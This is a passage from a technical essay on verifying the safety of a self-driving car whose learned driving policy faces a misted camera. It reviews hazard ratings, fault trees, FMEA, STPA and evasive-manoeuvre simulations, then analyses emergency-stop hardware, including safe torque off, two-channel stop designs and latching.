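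A hazard analysis can also rate the risk to people outside the vehicle. *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (Stolte, Bagschik and colleagues, 2017) does this for a truck that shields road workers on German motorways. The truck follows them along the hard shoulder at up to 12 km/h with nobody aboard. The paper gives complete ratings for both missed and needless stops, which is unusual because companies rarely publish these analyses.

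| Malfunction and situation | S | E | C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails to stop and drifts into a lane carrying a convoy of trucks | S2 | E4 | C2 | ASIL B |
| Fails to stop and drifts into a lane carrying cars | S3 | E4 | C1 | ASIL B |
| Fails to stop with a person standing between it and a parked vehicle | S2 | E2 | C1 | QM |
| Brakes unexpectedly at 4 m/s² in a convoy, under manual driving at up to 90 km/h | S2 | E4 | C2 | ASIL B |
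| Brakes unexpectedly at full force in the same convoy | S2 | E4 | C3 | ASIL C |

The case of a person standing in the truck's path gets the lowest rating because such obstacles are rare and people can step aside from a vehicle this slow. Stolte and colleagues rated the whole task of detecting obstacles as QM for the same reason. These ratings apply only to this vehicle in its operational design domain (ODD), so they cannot be carried over to a car at 50 km/h.

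The two braking rows assume a following driver who is 35 metres behind, takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². At 90 km/h that driver can avoid a vehicle braking at 4 m/s², but hits one braking at 8 m/s². A driver with the same reaction time and braking, following the car with the blurred camera at 50 km/h, needs a gap of about 13 metres if the car brakes at 4 m/s² and about 25 metres if it brakes at 8 m/s². The larger gap is close to the two seconds that driving instructors commonly teach, and many drivers in town leave less. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* describes an earlier simulation of almost this case, in which a remotely driven vehicle lost its connection on an urban road and braked in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. That fallback was judged unsafe under the assumptions used.

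These calculations partly support the rating, but they depend on assumptions about the driver. Stolte and colleagues say that their severity and controllability classes are based purely on expert judgement, and that the group needed several rounds to agree even for such a simple vehicle.

A third approach treats the vehicle's own fallback as the means of controlling the hazard. Arab, Khaleghi and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Verification for Evasive Collision Avoidance in Autonomous Vehicles with Enhanced Resolutions*, redefine controllability as the ability of the minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM) to avoid the event or make it less severe. Their analysis assumes that perception and planning are highly reliable, so it does not cover the misted camera.

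*Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* addresses that problem more directly by proposing a measure called transferability, the ability to hand over to a fallback and reach a safe state before the fault can cause harm. It grades transferability from T0 (seamless) to T3 (no achievable fallback) and compares the class that designers claim with the class that evidence supports in a given scene. The designers of the example car might claim T1, a reliable stop at the roadside, because it has radar and side cameras. But parked cars fill the kerb on this street, so the best available outcome is T2, a controlled stop in the lane. The developer would then have to qualify the claim, test further or keep the car off such streets.

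A rating based on the fallback can easily become circular, because a developer could use a good fallback to lower the ASIL and then cite the same fallback as the measure that satisfies that ASIL. Under the proposal, developers may not do this unless the fallback is part of the system as originally defined. The proposal leaves the official ASIL procedure unchanged. The proposed classes are not part of ISO 26262, and developers would still have to calibrate the thresholds for each type of vehicle and ODD.

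### Where a fault tree ends

Fault tree analysis begins with one unwanted event and works back through the combinations of causes that could produce it. For the example, the event might be "the car keeps driving when its camera is too blurred for safe driving". That requires both a blurred camera and a failed response. The response can fail because the image monitor misses the blur, the stop request never reaches the brakes, or the brakes do not act. Analysts can trace the last two causes down to connectors, power supplies and valves, and give each part a failure rate.

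The fault tree's branch through the policy is much shorter. If the monitor misses the blur, the car is safe only if the policy slows it down anyway. In a modular system, an analyst could trace a failure to slow down to perception or planning. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) explains that fault trees depend on modules with well-defined objectives, and that a policy trained end to end is hard to divide into such modules. The analyst therefore has to leave "policy keeps its speed" as an event with no causes beneath it and no known rate.

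Testing could supply a rate, but the arithmetic is treacherous:

*P*(drives on) = *P*(blur) × *P*(monitor misses it, given blur) × *P*(policy keeps its speed, given a missed blur)

Suppose the monitor misses blur in one blurred scene in a hundred, and the policy keeps its speed in one blurred scene in a hundred. If the two errors are independent, they occur together in one blurred scene in ten thousand. But the monitor may miss mainly faint, even blur that also misleads the policy. The policy could then keep its speed in nearly all the scenes the monitor misses, and the true figure would be close to one in a hundred.

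A useful fault tree for a learned policy has to include patterns of error over time, as well as the parts that either work or fail in a traditional tree. A policy that fails to detect a pedestrian in a single frame can brake a little harder in the next, but a long enough run of missed detections uses up the distance the vehicle needs to stop.

### Failure modes of the camera and of the training

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) starts with a system's components. Analysts list the ways each component can fail and trace each failure to its effect. *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (2020) applies FMEA to a vehicle's front camera, which it divides into lens, body, colour filter, image sensor and image processor. Each failure produces either no image or an altered image. A missing image is easy to detect because the data stop arriving. A blurred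 image is harder to detect because it still reaches the policy on time and in the right format.

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is hard to apply to a learned driving policy because the obvious failure mode, "wrong trajectory", covers everything from a slight overshoot to driving into a pedestrian. FMEA is easier to apply to a network with a short list of possible outputs. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) uses it to rank the mistakes of a traffic-sign classifier, such as reading a limit of 60 km/h as 120. An analyst can judge how dangerous each mistake is without knowing why the network makes it. A policy that outputs a trajectory has too many possible outputs to list, but analysts can group its errors by their effect on the vehicle.

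Fault injection can fill in some of the missing effects. In *Enhancing Safety Assurance for Automated Driving Systems by Supporting Operation Simulation*, Su, Kang and colleagues (2023) simulated a camera-based object detector in different lighting and covered parts of the picture. The detector worked well in daylight and at dawn but was vulnerable to solid obstructions. An analyst can use this result to decide which camera failures deserve attention, but it does not show whether the car would stop, because the detector is only one part of the driving system.

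Other analysts have applied FMEA to the process that produces the network instead of the network itself. Torc, a developer of self-driving trucks, presented a machine-learning FMEA in 2025 with the testing company TÜV Rheinland, and published a template for it. For each step from data collection to deployment and monitoring, teams write down what could go wrong, why, and how to prevent it. For the misted camera, one entry might be that the training recordings contain no blurred images because engineers discarded them as defective. The policy would then have had no training in slowing down for blur, and the remedy would be to keep such recordings or create them artificially.

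This version has the component specifications that the policy lacks, because a team can say what a data filter or a labelling step is supposed to do. It is good at finding the causes of failures that a test of the finished car would reveal but not explain. But a team can correct every entry on the worksheet and still train a policy that does not stop. For example, including blurred images in the training data gives the network a chance to learn the right response to them, but the team still has to test whether it did.

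### Unsafe control actions

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which the engineer Nancy Leveson developed, treats accidents as failures of control. Analysts name the losses they want to prevent, draw the system as controllers that send commands and receive feedback, and look for commands that would be unsafe in some context. They then investigate why the system might issue such a command and write requirements to prevent it. A command can be unsafe even when no component has failed, so the method covers poor decisions as well as faults.

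A command can be unsafe in four ways, and each one yields a requirement for the example car.

| How the stop command is unsafe | In the example | Possible requirement on the vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The car keeps driving at 50 km/h as the picture blurs | Never drive too fast to stop within the visible distance |
| Given needlessly | One raindrop on a sound camera makes the car brake hard in front of its follower | Brake gently unless a collision threatens |
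| Given too late | The car passes the last free space at the kerb before it begins to stop | Start the manoeuvre within a set time after image quality falls below a limit |
| Released too soon | The lens clears for a moment and the car moves off, then mists up again | Stay stopped until checks confirm that the cause has gone |

All four requirements concern the vehicle, so a tester can apply them even if nobody can interpret the policy. The requirement on visible distance sets a speed limit. If the blurred camera shows obstacles only up to 20 metres ahead, and the car needs half a second to respond and then brakes at 4 m/s², its speed must not exceed about 39 km/h. This limit depends on the 20-metre figure, which something on the car has to estimate. If a network makes that estimate from the same blurred picture, the tester faces the same problem in verifying that network.

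A requirement of this kind can also be assigned to a simpler component. Stolte and colleagues initially assigned ASIL D to the requirement that the truck stay within the markings of the hard shoulder. They then added a limit on the steering angle, so that a faulty truck could only drift slowly into traffic and other drivers would have more time to react. They assigned ASIL D to this limit instead and lowered the lane-keeping requirement to ASIL B. A speed cap that takes effect when perception deteriorates could similarly make the outcome for the example car less dependent on the policy.

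To explain why a learned policy would issue an unsafe command, analysts using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) need the specification that the policy lacks. In *UniSTPA*, Kou, Lyu and colleagues (2025) note that conventional STPA represents an entire end-to-end system as a single controller, which hides its internal workings. They extend the analysis to the model's internal modules and the development process. In their case study of an automated motorway driving function, 11 of the 14 unsafe control actions they present arise before deployment. One is a set of training scenes that omits the harsh light at tunnel entrances, and another is a validator that overlooks conflicting trajectories in dense traffic.

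The study covers end-to-end systems with separate perception and planning modules that are trained together. A single undivided network would have no such modules to show in a diagram. Kou and colleagues rate their method "strong" for learning-based systems and ordinary STPA "moderate", but the case study includes no independent check of whether the additional hazards lead to failures on the road. They leave quantitative measures to future work.

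Senczyszyn and colleagues look for the causes of hazards by experiment. They divide a mission into phases and test the trained policy separately in each, while adding noise to the sensors, covering up to half the field of view, delaying the image by up to five frames or slowing the actuators. They demonstrated the method on a simulated delivery drone trained for 20 million time steps. For a self-driving car, the phases might be driving along the lane, slowing down, choosing a place to stop, standing still and moving off. A tester would cover more and more of the image until the car no longer stopped in time, and use the result to set the threshold for a run-time monitor.

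That threshold holds only for one version of the policy and the disturbances that the testers chose. Senczyszyn and colleagues state that the method gives no formal guarantee for an arbitrary neural policy. It also needs people to interpret the results. The test case was a drone avoiding trees, so it did not cover the risk that a driver following closely would hit a vehicle that stops.

### An evasive manoeuvre at a T-junction

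*Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat, 2026) combines several of these methods and uses the result in simulation. It analyses an evasive minimum risk manoeuvre, in which the car may swerve or even slide to avoid a crash that braking alone would not prevent. The paper uses HARA to identify hazards and losses and STPA to identify unsafe control actions. It connects them with a state machine, which lists the conditions a system can be in and the events that move it from one to another. The states run from normal driving through a detected hazard to an imminent collision and an evasive manoeuvre. The car then either recovers or enters a failed state, followed by a response to the accident. Test designers can target each of these transitions.

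In the case study, a large truck pulls out at a T-junction and blocks the road. Arab and colleagues ran 1,880 simulations in four sweeps. The main sweep covered 1,165 feasible combinations of the car's speed and the time left before collision on a road with good grip.

| Outcome in the main sweep | Share of combinations |
|---|---|
| Fully avoidable | 44.5% |
| Avoidable only by aggressive manoeuvring | 36.1% |
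| Not avoidable, but the car can soften the impact | 1.9% |
| Neither avoidable nor softened | 18.2% |

The published shares add up to slightly more than 100 per cent. Steering raised the share of avoided collisions from 45 per cent with braking alone to 81 per cent, and roughly halved the average impact speed, from 18.9 to about 9 km/h. The intermediate mode, in which the car cannot avoid the truck but can still reduce the damage, applied in only 22 combinations. Arab and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the junction, which they say makes stopping and steering round the truck about equally difficult. Their figures only partly support this, because in about 36 per cent of combinations steering avoided a crash that braking could not. They also checked the combinations in which the car could neither avoid nor soften the crash, and found none in which it could have stopped in time.

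A tester who picked 25 combinations at random would more likely than not miss the intermediate mode, and might approve a car whose damage-reducing function had never run. The 1.9 per cent is a share of the grid, in which every combination counts equally, so it does not estimate how often real emergencies at such junctions would be of this kind. It also describes only one junction, with the truck always moving at 10 km/h.

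Anyone who ran the same fine grid of simulations would have found the same 22 combinations, so Arab and colleagues go too far in concluding that only the combined method could have produced the finding. The hazard analysis added a reason to look for the intermediate mode and a record of why it mattered. The reported 100 per cent coverage of hazards and unsafe control actions is also limited, because it covers only the lists that the analysts themselves drew up.

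The simulated car used a planner that searches for a path by growing a tree of randomly sampled movements, not a learned policy, and the simulation assumed that perception worked. Evasive steering always avoided the truck with more than 1.3 seconds left, but it succeeded in at most about a quarter of cases with 0.7 seconds or less. A misted camera that recognises the truck 0.7 seconds late could therefore turn a certain escape into a probable crash. The case study indicates what a car could physically achieve with good information, which is a useful upper limit for judging a learned policy, but it does not show how close any such policy would come.

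### What happens after standstill

The simulations end when the car has avoided the truck or hit it, and many hazard analyses of stopping similarly end when the car reaches the minimal risk condition (MRC). But a car stopped in a lane can still cause the losses the analysis is meant to prevent. Another driver may run into it, its passengers may step out into traffic, or it may block an ambulance.

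Standstill can be analysed like any other operating mode. Stolte and colleagues included a case in which the truck has stopped on a sloping hard shoulder and then rolls into the next lane. They rated this hazard ASIL B, the same as a failure to stop.

Analysts also need to know why the car stopped. Kröger and Brettin list nearly thirty reasons for an MRM, and the misted camera could fall under either a hardware fault in the sensor system or an ODD limit, where the sensor system no longer provides reliable information. A damaged seal and a passing change in the weather may give the policy identical input. The difference matters after the stop, because the weather may clear within minutes but a damaged seal needs repair.

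Kröger and Brettin examined five of the reasons with scenario trees. They started from one cause, such as a power supply failure in the car, asked a series of yes-or-no questions, and followed each answer to an end state. In most branches, the car started its manoeuvre and reached the MRC safely. In some, it would have kept driving in breach of traffic rules or its design limits. Many branches ended with the car temporarily back on the road, sometimes with part of its driving system defective, which gives the remote operator an additional responsibility.

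The operator has to choose between leaving the car where it is, returning it to traffic and "limping" it to a better place. On the example street, Kröger and Brettin would have the operator check whether the car can move out of the lane, and leave it there if moving would add to the risk. Moving could add to the risk because the connection might drop halfway, the defective car might swerve into the oncoming lane, or other drivers, used to a stationary car, might not expect it to move. The operator has to judge these risks partly through the camera that caused the stop.

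A simple comparison shows what information the decision requires. Let *r* be the risk of a collision per minute where the car stands, *s* the risk per minute at the better place, *T* the number of minutes until help arrives, and *p* the risk of a collision during the move. As long as these risks are small, moving the car is the safer choice if

*p* < (*r* − *s*) × *T*.

The case for moving is stronger when the wait is long or the position is bad. Kröger and Brettin attach no probabilities to the branches of their trees, and they describe the risk levels in their diagrams as illustrative. The trees came from two brainstorming sessions with at most eight participants and cover only private cars. They are evidence that the decisions are complicated, but they do not measure how often each one arises.

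Sometimes staying stopped and moving may both be unacceptably risky. Kröger and Brettin suggest that manufacturers could then narrow the ODD so that a car drives only where an MRM can end acceptably. For the example car, the manufacturer would have to decide before the journey whether stopping in the lane on this street is tolerable. If it is not, the car should not use the street, even if its policy drives well there.

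### Rankings without failure rates

None of these methods measures how often a learned policy fails. HARA ranks a failure by its consequences and circumstances, and STPA identifies unsafe commands without estimating their frequency. A fault tree can combine failure rates, but analysts must supply them. An analysis can also miss hazards that none of its participants thought of, a risk Stolte and colleagues warn about when analysts rely on expert knowledge alone.

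Hazard analysis can help set a target. *STEAM & MoSAFE* gives the example of an upper limit on the crash rate for each class of severity, which developers might express as an average distance between crashes. Finding out whether a policy meets the target is a separate task. The hazard is rated ASIL D whether the example car fails to stop for a pedestrian in one blurred scene out of two or one out of a million. To tell these two cases apart, someone has to test the policy on many blurred scenes and count the failures.

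## Calculations and bench tests of the emergency stop hardware

The fault tree for the car with the blurred camera has two hardware branches: the stop request never reaches the brakes, or the brakes do not act. If the stop signal bypasses the learned policy, engineers can verify this hardware much as they would verify the emergency stop on a crane or a press.

### From the stop signal to the wheels

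A button, a radio link or a watchdog can trigger an emergency stop. Engineers usually design all three so that the vehicle stops if the signal is lost. An emergency stop button has normally closed contacts, which carry current until someone presses it. Pressing the button breaks the circuit, and so does a cut wire or a loose plug. With a radio stop, the operator's transmitter sends a short message several times a second, and the vehicle stops if no valid message arrives within a set time. A shorter time limit stops the vehicle sooner but causes more needless stops where reception is poor.

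A watchdog is a timer that a computer must keep restarting. If the program hangs, the timer runs out and triggers the stop. The watchdog can't detect dangerous output from a program that is still running. If a neural network delivers a dangerous trajectory on time every tenth of a second, the timer never runs out and doesn't trigger the stop.

The signal then passes through two channels, each with its own input, logic and output. Either channel alone can stop the vehicle, which engineers call a "one out of two" arrangement. Both channels act on the brakes and on the inverter, which powers the motor. The driving computer also sends commands to the brakes and inverter, so the stop has to take effect at a point where those commands cannot cancel it.

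### How safe torque off blocks the inverter

An electric car's battery supplies direct current, but its motor usually needs three-phase alternating current. An inverter produces the alternating current by switching six transistors on and off thousands of times a second, in a pattern calculated by the motor controller. A small circuit called a gate driver operates each transistor. Without the switching pattern, the motor cannot produce driving torque.

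Texas Instruments' *Implementing STO functionality with diagnostic and monitoring for industrial motor drives* (2019) lists several places to interrupt this chain. The control software can set the requested torque to zero, or a circuit can block the switching pattern, disable the gate drivers, cut their power or disconnect the whole inverter. Setting the torque to zero is a poor choice for a car with a learned policy because it relies on the same software that carries out the policy's commands, while cutting the gate drivers' power works whatever the software does.

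Texas Instruments' *TUEV-Assessed Safe Torque Off (STO) Reference Design* describes a stop circuit with two channels. Each gate driver needs one power supply on the side that receives the switching pattern and another on the side that operates the transistor. One channel cuts the first supply, and the other cuts the second. Losing either supply turns off all six transistors. In bench measurements, Texas Instruments recorded response times of 2.8 milliseconds for one channel and 7.6 milliseconds for the other. A car at 50 km/h travels about 11 centimetres in 7.6 milliseconds, so the circuit's response time adds almost nothing to the stopping distance.

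The dangerous fault is a power switch that sticks on, because the motor runs normally until someone needs the stop. A microcontroller therefore turns each switch off for 200 microseconds at regular intervals and checks that its output falls. Capacitors keep the gate drivers powered during the test, so it does not disturb the motor. If a switch fails the test, the microcontroller shuts the motor down through the channel that still works. If a switch sticks on in both channels, the motor keeps running even when both inputs signal a stop.

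The testing organisation TÜV SÜD assessed this architecture as generally suitable for SIL 3 and performance level e. However, Texas Instruments leaves it to whoever builds the drive to calculate the failure rate, analyse faults common to both channels, and provide the diagnostic software. A vehicle developer who cites the assessment still has to do this work.

### Why a fast motor may need its windings short-circuited

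Turning off all six transistors is not always safe in a car. A permanent-magnet motor generates a voltage whenever it turns, and the voltage rises with speed. Above a certain speed it exceeds the inverter's supply voltage, and current flows back through the inverter's diodes even though every transistor is off. This uncontrolled generation can damage the inverter and the battery. Ragazzo, Dilevrano and colleagues (2023), in *Comparative Turn-off Safe Modes of Ferrite- and NdFeB- Interior PMSMs*, calculate the speed at which it begins:

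*n* = (30/π) × *V* / (√3 × *p* × *λ*)

Here *n* is the speed in revolutions per minute, *V* the supply voltage, *p* the number of pairs of magnetic poles and *λ* the flux linkage, a measure of how strongly the magnets act on the windings. Stronger magnets increase *λ*, so the problem starts at a lower speed.

The alternative is an active short circuit, in which the inverter connects the three windings to each other so that no harmful voltage appears outside the motor. But the initial surge of current can permanently weaken the magnets, and the sudden torque can overload the shaft.

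Ragazzo and colleagues compared both responses in computer models of two motors designed to the specifications of the Tesla Model 3's motor. For the motor with rare-earth magnets, they recommend turning the transistors off below 6,500 revolutions per minute (roughly 90 km/h with a typical nine-to-one reduction gear) and short-circuiting the windings above that speed. For the motor with weaker ferrite magnets, turning the transistors off was safe at every speed, while short-circuiting the windings when the magnets were cold was unsafe at almost every operating point below about 10,500 revolutions per minute. A developer who changes the motor therefore has to repeat the analysis.

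Shorting the windings also conflicts with the industrial design described above, because the inverter has to hold three transistors on and their gate drivers need power. A designer who wants both responses must keep that power available and add logic that selects the response by speed. The speed measurement then becomes part of the safety function, because a wrong reading could make the logic select the wrong response.

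### Brakes and steering

Neither response replaces the brakes, since a motor without power coasts and a short-circuited motor loses its braking effect as it slows down. The inverter described in SEW-Eurodrive's *Safe Torque Off function* has a safety-rated way to remove torque. It also has an output for controlling a brake, but the manufacturer has not evaluated that output for safety, so a developer who connects the brakes to it would be relying on an unrated output to slow the vehicle.

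Many heavy vehicles have spring-loaded parking brakes that air pressure keeps released, so the brakes engage if the pressure is lost. This design suits a haul truck on a closed site, but on a public road it could lock the wheels in front of a following driver. A passenger car more commonly needs stored hydraulic pressure or a second electrical supply to brake after a fault.

Steering must also keep working during an emergency stop. Suppose a car at 50 km/h is following a bend with a radius of 100 metres when its steering fails and the wheels straighten. Braking at 4 m/s², it needs 24 metres to stop. By the time it stops, it is about 2.9 metres off its intended path, enough to put it in the next lane or off the road.

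### A two-processor emergency stop

*An ISO 13849 compatible Emergency Stop System* (Wen and Tan, 2026), a master's thesis from Chalmers University of Technology, describes one of the few published designs for a complete emergency stop on an autonomous vehicle. Wen and Tan built the prototype with the truck manufacturer Volvo Group for vehicles in confined areas such as ports and mines. It has two channels. Channel A runs on a conventional processor core, and Channel B runs on a processor configured out of programmable logic. The processors have different memory layouts and run different code, so one design error is less likely to disable both.

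Each channel reads the stop button through its own contacts and runs a state machine with four states. It produces two signals: "Out", which requests a stop, and "Good", which indicates that the channel has found no fault in itself.

| State | Out | Good | How the channel leaves the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| INIT (starting up) | 0 | 0 | After 100 ms of checks, to RUN, or to ESTOP if the button is pressed |
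| RUN (normal operation) | 0 | 1 | To ESTOP on a stop request |
| ESTOP (stop requested) | 1 | 1 | To INIT after someone releases the button and presses a separate reset |
| ERROR (fault found) | 0 | 0 | To INIT after the fault clears and someone presses reset |

A diagnostic fault moves the channel from any of the other three states to ERROR. The Out signal is 0 in ERROR, as it is in RUN, so the circuit that acts on these signals must also stop the vehicle whenever Good is 0. If it used only the two Out signals, the vehicle could keep driving with both channels in ERROR. The prototype does not have this circuit yet.

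The channels also check each other, which Wen and Tan call cross-monitoring. Every 5 milliseconds, each channel sends the other a 32-bit message containing its status, a changing pattern, a sequence number to detect lost or repeated messages, and a checksum to detect corrupted ones. If valid messages stop arriving, or the channels disagree for 30 milliseconds, the receiving channel enters ERROR. A car at 50 km/h travels about 40 centimetres in 30 milliseconds.

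### Diagnostic coverage, failure rates and common causes

ISO 13849, the machinery standard for safety-related control systems, combines several quantities into a performance level. One of these is diagnostic coverage, the rate of dangerous failures that the system's own checks detect divided by the rate of all dangerous failures. Wen and Tan took a diagnostic coverage value for each part from a table in the standard and averaged the values.

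| Part | Channel A | Channel B |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 99% | 99% |
| Processor | 90% | 60% |
| Working memory | 90% | 90% |
| Program memory | 90% | 90% |
| Logic (average of the three rows above) | 90% | 80% |
| Outputs | 99% | 99% |
| Overall (inputs, logic and outputs) | 96% | 93% |

Channel B scores lower because its processor checks are less thorough. The thesis gives the minimum for each logic check as 60 per cent in one chapter and 90 per cent in another, and Channel B's processor check meets only the lower figure.

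The 99 per cent for outputs is too high. Cross-monitoring compares only the two channels' decisions, so it misses faults in the output drivers, as Wen and Tan acknowledge. If output coverage were zero, the same averaging would give 63 per cent for Channel A and just under 60 per cent for Channel B.

A plain average also weights every part equally, although the definition gives more weight to parts that fail more often. If the logic accounts for more than about 47 per cent of Channel B's dangerous failures, the channel's overall coverage falls below 90 per cent, the bottom of the standard's medium range. The result may still hold, because the standard's simplified table also allows performance level d with low coverage (60 to 90 per cent) if the other quantities are good enough.

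Mean time to dangerous failure (MTTFD) is the average time before a channel fails in a way that could prevent the stop. If the failure rate is constant, MTTFD is one divided by that rate. Wen and Tan estimated about 62 dangerous failures per billion hours for the two processors together, which gives roughly 1,830 years. The standard caps MTTFD at 100 years per channel, and anything from 30 to 100 years counts as high. Wen and Tan's calculation covers the chip but not the button, the wiring or the brakes.

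In a common-cause failure, one event, such as a voltage surge, disables both channels. If each channel fails to respond to one demand in 10,000 and the failures are independent, both fail about once in 100 million demands. If 2 per cent of the failures affect both channels at once, both fail about twice in a million demands, 200 times as often.

ISO 13849 handles this with a points system for preventive measures, in which a design needs at least 65 points. Wen and Tan scored 80:

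- 25 for protection against electromagnetic disturbance
- 20 for using dissimilar channels
- 15 for separating the channels
- 15 for monitoring electrical and thermal conditions
- 5 for analysing common causes

The 25 points are based on measures intended for a finished product, because the prototype had no electromagnetic testing. Without those points, the score is 55, which fails. The 15 points for separation are also debatable because both channels are on the same chip.

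Category 3 requires that no single fault disable the stop, but several undetected faults together still can. Wen and Tan claim performance level d based on Category 3, medium diagnostic coverage, a high MTTFD and a sufficient common-cause score. This level corresponds to between one dangerous failure per ten million hours and one per million. A thousand vehicles each running 4,000 hours a year would average between 0.4 and 4 such failures a year. A failure could cause an accident only if someone needed the stop before the fault was detected.

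### Fault injection on the bench

Wen and Tan unplugged single inputs from one channel and checked that the other channel detected the disagreement. They also sent commands over a serial connection to simulate errors in memory, the processor checks and the cross-monitoring. In every reported case, the observing channel entered the ERROR state, and the results were equivalent when the channels swapped roles.

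Most of the typed commands set the fault flag directly, so they tested the response to a detected fault but not the detection itself. Unplugging an input did test detection. Another test covered part of detection by altering a calculated checksum before the channel compared it with the stored one.

These tests therefore do not measure the coverage figures of 96 and 93 per cent. To measure coverage, testers would have to inject realistic faults at random and count how many the system detects. Supporting a coverage of 96 per cent with 95 per cent confidence would take at least 74 such faults, all detected.

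The prototype's outputs light lamps, so the tests did not include an inverter or a brake. Wen and Tan ran it at room temperature for limited periods, without vibration tests. Channel B's watchdog is software on the processor it supervises, and Wen and Tan state that a production version would need independent hardware. The prototype also has no radio stop. The thesis is good evidence that two dissimilar channels can supervise each other on one chip, but the performance level applies to a stop function that does not yet control an inverter or a brake.

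### Stopping after a complete electrical failure

Two electronic channels do not help if a lightning strike or electromagnetic attack disables all the electronics at once. In *General Fail-Safe Emergency Stopping for Highly Automated Vehicles*, Beyerer, Doll and colleagues designed an emergency stop that needs no electricity after such a failure.

While the car drives normally, a planning computer repeatedly calculates how hard the car should brake if the electronics failed within the next fraction of a second, and sets a hydraulic valve accordingly. A watchdog signal keeps a second valve closed, which holds back pressurized fluid in a reservoir. If the electronics fail, the signal stops and the second valve opens. The fluid then flows to the brakes through the first valve, which stays in its last position, and applies constant pressure until the car stops.

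The preset valve needs about 50 milliseconds to move, which creates a problem near places such as railway crossings. As the car approaches, the plan changes from stopping before the tracks to stopping beyond them. If the electronics failed while the valve was moving, the car could stop on the tracks. Beyerer and colleagues added a bypass that selects a fixed braking force, such as full braking, until the valve reaches its new position. The extra planning raised the computing time from about 30 to 120 milliseconds on a Raspberry Pi, a small low-cost computer.

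The researchers tested the parts of this system separately. On a straight test track, a car with the hydraulic prototype made 70 stops from about 30, 50 and 70 km/h at three valve settings. They disabled anti-lock braking and stability control, which would also stop working in a real failure. At each combination of speed and valve setting, the braking distance varied by less than 6 metres.

Beyerer and colleagues measured how far a car would drift sideways by using a second car without the prototype and holding its steering wheel straight by hand. In 36 stops from up to 80 km/h, the standard deviation of the sideways position was 0.77 metres after 80 metres of braking. They conclude that the car stays within a 3.5-metre motorway lane up to that distance, but this holds only for deviations of up to one standard deviation. A car 1.8 metres wide has 0.85 metres to spare on each side, so if the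 deviations follow a bell curve, about a quarter of 80-metre stops would end with part of the car outside the lane.

In simulations of a motorway entry and an urban left turn, the planner chose gentle braking where there was room and avoided stopping in the path of other traffic. Beyerer and colleagues could not calculate how many crashes the system would prevent, because they lacked realistic models of how other drivers would react. They had also not built the lock that would hold the steering wheel in place after a failure, so no car has performed the complete manoeuvre.

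*Safe Halt as Fail-safe Concept for Automated Driving Systems* (Ackermann, 2023) addresses a less extreme failure, in which the car has power but has lost its main perception or planning. The planner continually supplies an emergency path that ends in a minimal risk condition. If the main system fails, a separate module follows the last stored path and checks for obstacles with its own sensors. The module met its requirements in test runs that included objects in the car's path. Ackermann recommends validating the concept in public traffic.

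Both systems rely less on the driving computer after a failure, but they still depend on what it calculated beforehand. The hydraulic system takes its predictions of other vehicles from the normal planner. An end-to-end policy that outputs only a trajectory does not provide these predictions, so a developer would have to add another source. Ackermann's module can detect a car on the stored path, but it may miss an unsafe stopping place, such as one just beyond a blind bend, if there is no obstacle there for its sensors to detect.

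### Where independent channels meet

To test whether a stop path is independent, engineers look for anything that both channels share with each other or with the driving computer.

| Shared part | How one fault could defeat the stop | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Power supply | A voltage dip or surge disturbs both channels | Vary and interrupt the supply during a stop |
| Clock | Both channels' timers run slow, so neither detects a delay | Slow the clock and time the response with a separate instrument |
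| Network | Other messages delay or block the stop command | Flood the network, then disconnect it |
| Brake actuator | The driving computer's command cancels the stop | Command the brakes to release during a stop |

Cross-monitoring does not find these weaknesses because, as Wen and Tan point out, the channels still agree if a fault affects both in the same way. Texas Instruments allows both STO channels to share a power supply only with two independent protection circuits, so that one failed protector cannot expose both channels to excess voltage.

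ISO 13849 also covers hardware that a safety function shares with other software. The developer must show that the other software cannot block or delay the stop, even when that software is faulty. This is difficult when the stop logic runs on the same chip as a large neural network, because the stop logic and the network may compete for memory and communication links. Testers can measure the stop's response time with the network at full load, but they also need an argument that no heavier load can occur.

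A driving computer that keeps requesting torque can defeat a stop in less obvious ways. In the Texas Instruments design, the switching signals could feed enough current into a gate driver's inputs to power it after the stop channel has cut its supply. Two transistors prevent this by connecting the supply line to ground. Testers should hold the torque request at its maximum throughout the stop, because a test won't reveal such a path if the computer stops requesting torque as soon as someone presses the button.

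### Latching

The machinery rules require an emergency stop to latch, meaning it stays in effect until someone resets it, but a standard drive may not do this. Kollmorgen's drive documentation (*AXIS#.SAFEPARAM.STO.RESTARTACKMODE*) lists automatic restart as the default when the safe torque off (STO) input clears. SEW-Eurodrive warns that its inverter may restart automatically, depending on its settings. Texas Instruments removed latching from its STO concept in September 2021 (Texas Instruments, 2022), so a developer who uses the current version has to provide it elsewhere.

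Automatic restart is especially risky with a learned policy, which keeps producing commands while the vehicle is stopped, so a torque request may already be waiting when the stop signal clears. The drive manufacturer ABB similarly warns that a drive may start without a new command if a continuous start signal is present when its power returns. The manual section *Operation principle* describes a safer arrangement, in which the motor stays off after the STO contacts close until the drive receives a new start command. A vehicle also needs to wait for a separate start command after the stop signal clears.

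The Chalmers prototype latches in normal use, because it leaves ESTOP only after someone releases the button and separately presses reset. Under its published rules, however, a brief power cut could clear the stop if someone has released the button but not yet pressed reset. When power returns, both channels start in INIT and go to RUN if the button is released and they find no fault. Wen and Tan do not report a test of this sequence. A tester could run one by stopping the vehicle, releasing the button without pressing reset, interrupting the power and checking that the vehicle stays still while a torque request is present.

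### When nothing triggers the stop

Even a finished version of this hardware, with working brakes and a latch that survives a power cut, might not stop the car with the misted camera. There may be nobody on board to press the button, and the remote operator may not be watching. The driving computer is still running on time, so the watchdog does not time out, and both channels indicate no fault. If nobody intervenes, the car continues at 50 km/h.

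A developer could connect an image monitor to the same stop path, so that detecting blur has the same effect as pressing the button. Calculations and bench tests could still establish how reliably the car stops when the monitor sends a command. But if the monitor misses the blur, it sends no command, and the car's safety again depends on the learned policy, even if the hardware meets performance level e rather than d.

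## Mathematical proofs that a safe stop remains available

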